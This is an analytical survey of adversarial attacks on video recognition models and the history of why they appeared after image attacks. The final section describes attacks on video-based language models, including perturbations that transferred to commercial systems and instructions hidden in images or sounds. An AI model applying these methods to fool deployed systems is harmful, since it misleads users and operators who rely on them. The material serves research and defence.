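Zhipeng Wei and colleagues applied Opt-attack to video, but first looked for frames they could leave unchanged. The March 2018 attack had used the L2,1 norm to encourage changes to only a few frames, a method that requires gradients. Wei and colleagues instead tested each frame with a query.

The full difference $p = \hat x - x$ turns the original video into the second one. To test frame $t$, the attacker uses a mask $M_t$ that leaves this frame unchanged and applies the difference to all the others. The model returns a label $\hat y_t$ and its probability

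$$P\big(\hat y_t \mid x+p\cdot M_t\big).$$

If the label is still wrong and its probability is high, frame $t$ contributes little to the attack. Frames with the highest probabilities are therefore the first candidates for removal. If the correct label returns, the frame is not a candidate.

Take a four-frame clip of bowling and a second video labelled "archery", with invented scores:

| Original frame put back | Top label | Probability | Order of removal |
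|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archery | 91% | First |
| 2 | Archery | 55% | Third |
| 3 | Bowling | 62% | Keep in the attack |
| 4 | Archery | 78% | Second |

The attacker removes frame 1 from the attack, then frame 4. After each removal, the attacker checks that the label is still "archery" and measures the new distance to the boundary. If also removing frame 2 changes the label back to "bowling", the attacker keeps frames 2 and 3.

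The algorithm accepts any removal that leaves the label wrong, as long as the mean absolute perturbation is below a set bound. Above the bound, the removal must also make the perturbation smaller. The bound was 3 for untargeted attacks and 30 for targeted ones, on a scale of 0 to 255.

A standard saliency detector then selects the parts of each frame that stand out from their surroundings, covering 60% of the frame for untargeted attacks and 80% for targeted ones. The detector uses only the image and needs no queries to the model, whereas the saliency measure of Inkawhich and colleagues needed the model's gradients. Opt-attack then searches within the selected regions. The published pseudocode masks only the starting direction, but according to the text, perturbations are added only inside the mask, so the attacker presumably masks the later random changes too.

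### Could the ranking work without probabilities?

The ranking takes one query per frame, or 16 for a 16-frame clip, and requires the top label's probability. The boundary search, which takes most of the queries, requires only labels. Zhipeng Wei and colleagues state that their attacker sees both the top label and its probability, the same access as in V-BAD.

With only labels, the attacker in the example would still learn that frame 3 has to stay, but not whether to remove frame 1, 2 or 4 first. The attack could be made label-only by trying these frames in random order or ranking them by distance to the boundary, though the ranking would take more queries. Neither version was tested, so we don't know how much the probability helps. The probability is also harder to interpret in an untargeted attack, because putting back different frames can produce different wrong labels, and ranking the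 frames by probability then means comparing the model's confidence in different labels.

### Fewer queries, but larger changes

The experiments used 16 frames spread evenly over each video from UCF-101 and HMDB-51. One target was LRCN, a CNN+RNN model with an LSTM. The other was a 3D convolutional network that the paper calls C3D, although its design is later than the 2014 C3D. On UCF-101, LRCN had an accuracy of 64.92% and the 3D network 85.88%.

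The table gives the median number of queries, followed in brackets by the mean absolute perturbation over the whole video and the share of unperturbed pixels. For frame selection alone, the share of unperturbed pixels is also the share of unperturbed frames.

| Target | Selection | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | None | 17,998 (4.25; 0%) | 207,945 (9.09; 0%) |
| | Frames | 16,292 (4.09; 21%) | 313,229 (7.81; 28%) |
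| | Frames and regions | 12,940 (3.03; 54%) | 167,217 (10.86; 34%) |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | None | 12,360 (1.83; 0%) | 445,279 (13.48; 0%) |
| | Frames | 14,714 (1.88; 17%) | 566,719 (11.79; 23%) |
| | Frames and regions | 8,422 (1.84; 48%) | 399,655 (11.21; 47%) |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | None | 14,510 (2.89; 0%) | 205,287 (6.57; 0%) |
| | Frames | 13,537 (2.92; 27%) | 196,372 (8.36; 22%) |
| | Frames and regions | 10,616 (2.38; 57%) | 144,918 (9.61; 29%) |
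| LRCN, HMDB-51 | None | 18,655 (2.76; 0%) | 224,414 (3.86; 0%) |
| | Frames | 15,370 (2.80; 24%) | 339,367 (4.06; 29%) |
| | Frames and regions | 13,312 (1.54; 62%) | 206,120 (12.80; 43%) |

All these attacks had a fooling rate of 100%, because the search starts with a misclassified video and then shrinks the perturbation. The size of the final perturbation is more informative than the fooling rate.

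For untargeted attacks, the effect of frame selection alone ranged from 18% fewer queries to 19% more. Most of the consistent reduction came from adding region selection. The paper reports a reduction of more than 28% on both datasets, but its table gives 26.8% for C3D on HMDB-51.

On average, frame selection also excluded only about three or four of the 16 frames from the attack, a much smaller share than the March 2018 attack could leave unchanged.

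Searching for the frames, however, took about 12% of the queries in untargeted attacks and 39.75% in targeted ones. As a result, frame selection alone raised the number of queries for targeted attacks by 27% to 51% in three of the four cases. The perturbation in the selected areas also has to be stronger. For untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, it averaged 5.52, compared with 4.25 when the attack used every pixel.

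Targeted attacks with both kinds of selection needed 8% to 29% fewer queries than plain Opt-attack, partly because they stopped at a worse result. Against LRCN on HMDB-51, the attack used 8% fewer queries, but the mean perturbation more than tripled. Zhipeng Wei and colleagues explain that restricting the search directions can trap the search in a local optimum and end it early. They also suggest that the salient regions of the original video may matter little to the target class.

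Removing more frames might have worked better. In a preliminary test on C3D with 30 UCF-101 videos, targeted attacks with no bound left 72% of the video unperturbed, took about 210,000 queries and had a mean perturbation of 5.0. With the chosen bound of 30, they took 324,000 queries and had a mean perturbation of 8.5. The researchers chose the bound because it reduced the perturbation in the selected frames from 16.7 to 11.1.

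As in the V-BAD study, the results do not support the expectation that an image attack needs many more queries on video. Plain Opt-attack used a median of 12,360 to 18,655 queries in the untargeted video tests. Cheng and colleagues had reported averages of 71,100 to 237,342 on ImageNet, but the two studies stopped their searches at different points.

### Learning which frames to attack

Yan, Wei and Li argued in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (January 2020) that the attacker should choose frames according to how well the attack is going. They trained an agent to select frames, rewarding it for small perturbations and few queries. Their attack is score-based because it computes the perturbation with NES, the method V-BAD uses to estimate gradients from probabilities.

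With a limit of 30,000 queries, the November attack fooled C3D on 86% of UCF-101 videos, compared with 79% for the earlier 2019 attack, and left 63% of the frames unperturbed. It did not always need fewer queries. Against C3D on HMDB-51, it fooled 98% of videos instead of 78% but took 24,949 queries instead of 11,870. In targeted attacks with a limit of 60,000 queries, it succeeded on 32% to 41% of videos, while Opt-attack and the earlier 2019 attack succeeded on none.

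Yan and colleagues may have taken their perturbation sizes for the Opt-attack baseline from the 2019 paper instead of measuring them again. Three of the four match the 2019 figures to four decimal places, and the fourth differs by exactly 1. Yet the 2019 attacks succeeded on every video, while Yan and colleagues report that Opt-attack succeeded on only 57% to 76% within their query limit.

Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, came closer to a label-only attack. Their agent removes one frame at a time. Its reward is 1 if the label stays wrong, 0 if the correct label returns and −1 if it picks a frame it has already removed. Untargeted attacks therefore need only labels. For targeted attacks, they fine-tune the agent using the target label's probability.

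Wang and colleagues also replaced Opt-attack with a faster search from *Sign-OPT* (2019). In each new direction, the attacker goes the same distance as before and makes one query, instead of measuring the distance to the boundary. If the video at that point is misclassified, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is further away. Their printed formula swaps these two cases, so following it literally would make the search lengthen the distance. On images, *Sign-OPT* reports 5 to 10 times fewer queries.

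The table gives average queries for untargeted attacks on video, all aiming for a mean perturbation of at most 3.

| Target | Opt-attack | 2019 attack | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 54,314 | 49,649 | 13,306 | 4,173 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,012 | 12,585 | 4,945 | 2,202 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 21,328 | 29,071 | 4,274 | 2,637 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 24,857 | 29,340 | 4,458 | 2,704 |

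The faster search helped more than the selection of frames and regions in all four cases and in the four targeted tests. The last column leaves out the queries used to train the agent, which averaged 17,601. Compared with using Sign-OPT alone, the attacker would save that many queries after 2 to 11 videos, depending on the model and dataset.

The 2019 attack looks worse in this comparison than in its own paper, probably because region selection was left out. The attack left only 15% to 20% of pixels unperturbed, but restricting it to 60% of each frame would have left at least 40% unperturbed.

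### Patches and scattered pixels, 2023 to 2026

*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Kaixun Jiang, Chen and colleagues, March 2023) presented STDE, a label-only attack that pastes rectangles from another video onto selected frames. (V-BAD's first author is a different Jiang.) An evolutionary search combines and varies the rectangles, keeps only versions that the model misclassifies, and favours those with the smallest total area. The search uses this area as graded feedback, which the labels don't provide.

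STDE fooled three models on every test video from UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. Untargeted attacks took 1,800 to 2,798 queries on average, with patches covering 0.7% to 6.1% of the video. Targeted attacks took 2,700 to 8,310 queries, with patches covering 7.0% to 26.1%. The patches are plainly visible, and when footage from the target class fills a quarter of a video, the target label is partly correct.

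Kaixun Jiang and colleagues also tested an earlier attack, which covers part of the video with floating viewer comments, once with the model's probabilities and once with its predicted labels alone. With labels alone, the attack's fooling rate was 9 to 17 percentage points lower in five of six tests and 3 points higher in the sixth.

V-DSA, from *Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), changes a small number of scattered pixels. A generator first produces a starting video without queries, relying on similarities between the features of image and video models. An evolutionary search then refines the video using only predicted labels. Optical flow links the perturbed pixels from frame to frame, which leaves fewer positions to choose independently. The paper claims to be the first to study sparse video attacks. This can be true only of attacks that limit the number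 of pixels, because the March 2018 attack already limited the number of frames it changed.

Researchers are still improving the boundary search. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes the difficulty that Opt-attack addressed in 2018, that labels change only near the boundary. In September 2026, *GuidedRay* addressed how to choose the direction in targeted label-only attacks, the stage at which the 2019 video attack selected its frames.

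## Why video models were attacked years after image models

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image classifiers in December 2013. Wei and colleagues published the first comparable attack on a video classifier in March 2018, four years and three months later. Other techniques moved from images to video much faster.

| Technique | Images | Video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed from gradients | December 2013 | March 2018 | 51 months |
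| Queries to a commercial service | February 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| Universal perturbation | October 2016 | March 2018 | 17 months |
| Gradient estimated from scores | August 2017 | April 2019 | 20 months |
| Search using predicted labels | December 2017 | November 2019 | 23 months |

In the March 2017 entry, Hosseini and colleagues tested Google's service by inserting whole photographs instead of adding a perturbation. Every technique in the table except the basic gradient attack reached video within two years. An explanation of the long delay must therefore identify something that held researchers back from 2014 to 2017 and mattered less by early 2018.

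### Four claims to be first

In March 2018, Wei and colleagues claimed to be the first to explore adversarial examples in videos, and later narrowed the claim to the first white-box attack. They were the first to compute small perturbations with a video model's gradients, but others had already tried to fool video classifiers in other ways.

In November 2018, Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke wrote that nobody had yet studied adversarial attacks on video or action recognition. At least three groups already had: Wei and colleagues in March, Li and colleagues in July, and Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz in September. The Duke paper cites none of them, and it was first only with attacks that follow the gradient through optical flow back to the frames.

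V-BAD was the first black-box attack on video to estimate the gradient from scores. Jiang and colleagues call it the first black-box attack on video without that qualification, and they cite the three earlier white-box attacks but not the Google experiments or the Duke transfer test.

The March 2018 study had measured how adversarial examples transfer between four video models, and the Duke study had measured transfer between optical flow algorithms. Yet in October 2021, Zhipeng Wei and colleagues described their work as the first on transfer-based black-box attacks against video models, and wrote that nobody had explored how video adversarial examples transfer. Their review of black-box attacks on video lists four query attacks and omits both earlier tests. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to methods designed to make perturbations of individual clips transfer better, though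 the universal attack U3D, from the same year, was also built for transfer.

Some of these groups apparently did not know of one another's work or did not think it relevant, so a claim to be first is poor evidence that nobody had tried the same thing before.

### Computing gradients across many frames

A gradient attack runs the model forwards on the video, then works backwards through the layers to compute how each input value affects the loss. The backward pass uses each layer's results from the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory. The time and memory required both grow roughly in proportion to the number of frames.

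For a single short clip, the memory is modest. C3D's first layer applies 64 filters to 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels and produces

$$16 \times 112 \times 112 \times 64 \approx 12.8 \text{ million}$$

values. All eight convolutional layers together produce about 23.4 million, which take up 94 megabytes at four bytes each. The software also stores other intermediate results, but a high-end consumer graphics card of 2017 had 11 gigabytes of memory, more than a hundred times as much.

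A laboratory that could train a video model could also compute the gradients needed to attack it. Training requires the same backward pass as a gradient-based attack, usually for many clips at once, and also a gradient for every parameter. Tran and colleagues had already trained one such model, C3D, from scratch in 2014.

Time was a more serious problem. Wei and colleagues report how long one iteration of their attack took for different numbers of frames, but not what hardware they used. The last two columns of the table assume 100 iterations per video, and the last column gives the total time for the 3,783 test videos in the standard UCF-101 split that Li and colleagues used.

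| Frames | Seconds per iteration | Time for one video | Time for 3,783 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.853 | 4.8 minutes | 12.5 days |
| 20 | 1.367 | 2.3 minutes | 6.0 days |
| 10 | 0.612 | 1.0 minute | 2.7 days |
| 5 | 0.346 | 35 seconds | 1.5 days |
| 1 | 0.0947 | 9 seconds | 10 hours |

Nearly two weeks on one machine is a long time for one experiment, and a study needs many. Wei and colleagues measured transfer by computing perturbations on four models, using 20 frames. This would have taken about 24 days with the full test set. Their reported percentages are consistent with samples of 62 to 69 videos per model, which would take about ten hours in total. Computing time is a plausible reason for the small samples, though Wei and colleagues do not give a reason.

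Computing time is a poor explanation for why there were no attacks at all. Even at five minutes per video, a test on 50 videos would take just over four hours. The fast gradient sign method, known since December 2014, needs only one gradient per video. At 2.853 seconds per video, it would process the whole UCF-101 test set in three hours, or in 30 hours on a machine ten times slower. Several machines could also share the work, because each video can be attacked separately.

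Wei and colleagues give computing time as a reason for perturbing only a few frames, not for the lack of earlier attacks. Li and colleagues' concern about computing time applies to attackers who must keep up with a live camera, but someone testing recorded videos can let the computer run overnight.

### Did larger inputs require more queries?

Jiang and colleagues name the size of video inputs as a key reason for the field's lack of progress on black-box attacks. One of their 32-frame clips has about 4.8 million values, which is 32 times as many as an ImageNet photograph at the usual size and 1,568 times as many as the 3,072 in an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs often used in attack research.

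They predicted a hundredfold rise in queries, which would mean roughly ten million per video. But their own figures for images suggest a slower increase. Attacks needed around 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet, so queries rose only about tenfold while the input size rose 49-fold. If the same relationship held for video, a 32-frame clip would need nearly 800,000 queries.

The pixel-by-pixel baseline in the V-BAD study averaged far fewer than ten million queries. Its averages are too low because they exclude videos on which the attack failed within 300,000 queries. But against I3D, the baseline succeeded within that limit on 96% to 97% of videos, so a typical video did not need ten million. The result is less clear for the CNN+LSTM model on UCF-101, where the baseline succeeded on only 60.4% of videos and the true average could be much higher.

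The predicted hundredfold increase therefore did not occur, at least for I3D. Researchers may still have believed the prediction and been discouraged by it, but this could only explain a delay after August 2017, when *ZOO* introduced gradient estimation from scores for images. It does not explain why nobody published a white-box attack on video in the years before.

### Optical flow, clip boundaries and software

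The standard optical flow algorithms were an obstacle to attacking motion networks. But C3D, CNN+RNN models and the frame network of a two-stream model read the frames directly, so optical flow did not protect them. Neural networks that compute optical flow had existed since 2015, so a differentiable replacement was available well before the Duke group used one. At most, optical flow discouraged attacks on the most accurate systems of the time, many of which relied on it.

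Unknown clip boundaries are a problem only when the attacker cannot control how the system divides the video. In a laboratory test on recorded videos, the researcher cuts the clips and knows where each one starts. Neither the March nor the November 2018 study had to deal with misalignment. Misalignment helps explain why attacks on live feeds needed special methods, but not why attacks on recorded clips took so long.

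Public attack libraries were written for images, and adapting them to video takes some work. But Li and colleagues used attacks from one such library on C3D in 2018 when they investigated the boundary problem, and the formulas for the fast gradient sign method and PGD are the same for an array of any shape. The introductions to the March 2018, July 2018, Duke and V-BAD papers don't mention missing software as an obstacle. This is weak evidence, since researchers who gave up because of software problems would not have published a paper about it.

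### Did researchers consider the result obvious?

White-box image attacks largely work on video when applied frame by frame, and researchers who expected this may have seen little point in testing them. In 2018, Wei and colleagues used an image attack applied to each frame as their baseline because no video attack existed for comparison. Their own attack fooled the model on every video when it could change all 40 frames. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) likewise notes that white-box image attacks can be adapted to action recognition.

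The attacks of March, July and November 2018 also fit the explanation that a simple frame-by-frame attack seemed too obvious to publish, because each added something that an image attack lacks. But researchers interested in time and motion for their own sake would have chosen the same subjects. All of these papers were written after the delay ended, so they cannot show what others believed in 2015.

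The expectation that image attacks would also work on video models was much less reliable when the attacker had no access to the target's gradients. In V-BAD, the perturbation directions taken from image networks were almost unrelated to the video model's true gradient before the attacker corrected them with queries.

### New models and datasets

Carreira and Zisserman presented I3D in 2017, the same year the Kinetics dataset was released. The first white-box attack followed within about a year, which fits the idea that researchers had been waiting for a strong public video model and a large dataset.

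The first attackers used neither of them, however. The March, July and November 2018 studies all used UCF-101, which dates from 2012, and attacked kinds of model that were already several years old, such as C3D from 2014. Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz were the first of these researchers to attack I3D, in September 2018. Suitable targets had therefore existed for at least three years before anyone published an attack on them.

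I3D and Kinetics may have helped prompt the attacks indirectly by drawing more people to video recognition. Practical use of video classifiers probably helped too. Li and colleagues justify their study by the spread of these classifiers in surveillance, self-driving cars and elderly care, where a wrong label could hurt someone. The best evidence is Google's video service, which Hosseini and colleagues attacked in the month it launched. The launch clearly prompted that attack, though one case cannot establish a general rule.

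### Detection, segmentation and speech

Researchers also came late to areas other than video. Akhtar and colleagues describe the attacks published before 2018 as a first generation that concentrated on image classification, and find that later work paid more attention to other tasks. They attribute the popularity of image classifiers as targets partly to classification being a fundamental task in pattern recognition.

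Wei and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Cihang Xie and others for attacks on object detection, in which a model finds and labels the objects in an image, and semantic segmentation, in which it labels every pixel. For audio, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Carlini and Wagner, who made small changes to sound waves. These citations give only a rough order, since earlier attacks may have existed.

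| Task | Early attack | Time since December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection and segmentation | 2017 | 3 to 4 years |
| Video classification | March 2018 | 4 years and 3 months |
| Speech and other audio | 2018 or earlier | up to 5 years |

Detection and segmentation models process one image at a time, so neither the number of frames nor optical flow can have delayed attacks on them. Those attacks still took more than three years to appear. Attacks on video models followed no more than about 14 months after the 2017 paper, so obstacles specific to video can explain little of the delay.

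The comparison is imperfect because these tasks had their own obstacles. A detector can return dozens of labelled boxes, so an attacker first has to decide what counts as success. A video classifier returns a single label, as an image classifier does, so extending image attacks to it should have been easier in this respect. Perhaps the computation needed to process many frames cancelled out that advantage.

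Audio offers another way to test whether input size mattered. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so ten seconds of speech has 160,000 values, about as many as one colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels. If input size had determined the order in which researchers attacked different kinds of model, they should have attacked speech models well before video models. The 2018 date for audio does not show such a lead, although an older attack on speech would change that.

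Most likely, the field started small and worked on its standard task first, then spread to others as it grew. Akhtar and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defences in the roughly three years after their first survey, which covered the literature up to the start of 2018. Video attacks began at about the same time as this expansion. As more researchers looked for new problems, someone was likely to work on even those that were resource-intensive or seemed obvious. Counting papers by task and year would test this explanation better than relying on the reasons that individual papers give in their introductions.

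### Do attacks on video still lag behind?

In December 2020, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* still described the work on attacking video models as limited and cited only eight papers on it. In April 2024, *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* described attacks on action recognition as broadly investigated but found little research on defences.

Language models that answer questions about videos were also attacked later than those that work with still images. In March 2024, Li, Gao and colleagues presented in *FMM-Attack* what they call the first attack designed for video-based language models. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on models that combine language with still images, which hides instructions in images or sounds. The delay for video was thus about a year, compared with more than four years for classifiers.

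*FMM-Attack* is also a direct descendant of the March 2018 attack. With $E$ again for the perturbation and $M$ for the mask that selects frames, it minimises

$$\lambda_1\|M\cdot E\|_{2,1} - \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{video}} - \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{LLM}}.$$

Wei and colleagues used the L2,1 norm. $\ell_{\text{video}}$ measures how much the perturbation changes the features extracted from the video, and $\ell_{\text{LLM}}$ measures how much it changes the last hidden layer of the language model. The mask selects the frames with the most movement, which make up less than 20% of the total. The attack made models give wrong answers and sometimes meaningless strings of characters. Li, Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 PGD steps per attack, and each experiment needed only one graphics card.

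Longer videos have revived the argument about computing time. In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider iterative attacks such as PGD impractical for videos with thousands of frames. A six-minute video at 25 frames per second has 9,000 frames. At the speed of the 2018 attack, about 0.07 seconds per frame, one iteration would take almost 11 minutes and 100 iterations about 18 hours. Modern hardware is faster, but the models are also much larger. An attacker has to perturb every frame unless they know which ones the model samples.

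Zhang and colleagues instead train a generator that produces a perturbation for each frame without further optimisation. The first stage of training alone took 1.4 million steps on eight graphics cards. To save time when comparing the generator with an iterative attack, they had the iterative attack use a single perturbation for all the frames within each second, which may have put that attack at a disadvantage. As in 2018, the amount of computation required affected the design of the attack and the experiments but did not prevent them. The generator's perturbations also worked against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, two commercial systems whose internals the attackers could not access.

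The generator processes every frame as a separate image, and most of its training data consists of still images. Attacks on video can therefore use much of the same methods as attacks on images, even when the target is a black box. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations on an image-language model and also used a method from attacks on text, changing a single character in each question. The text change alone succeeded in 37.11% of cases on average, and combining it with the perturbed videos raised the figure to 76%.

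There are still far fewer studies of video than of images. In March 2026, Jain and colleagues surveyed 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models. Of these, 58 involve images or video, but only four deal specifically with video, fewer than the nine that involve audio. The survey excludes preprints that have not passed peer review, so it probably misses some of the newest video attacks. But it also excludes such preprints on images, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain such a large difference.
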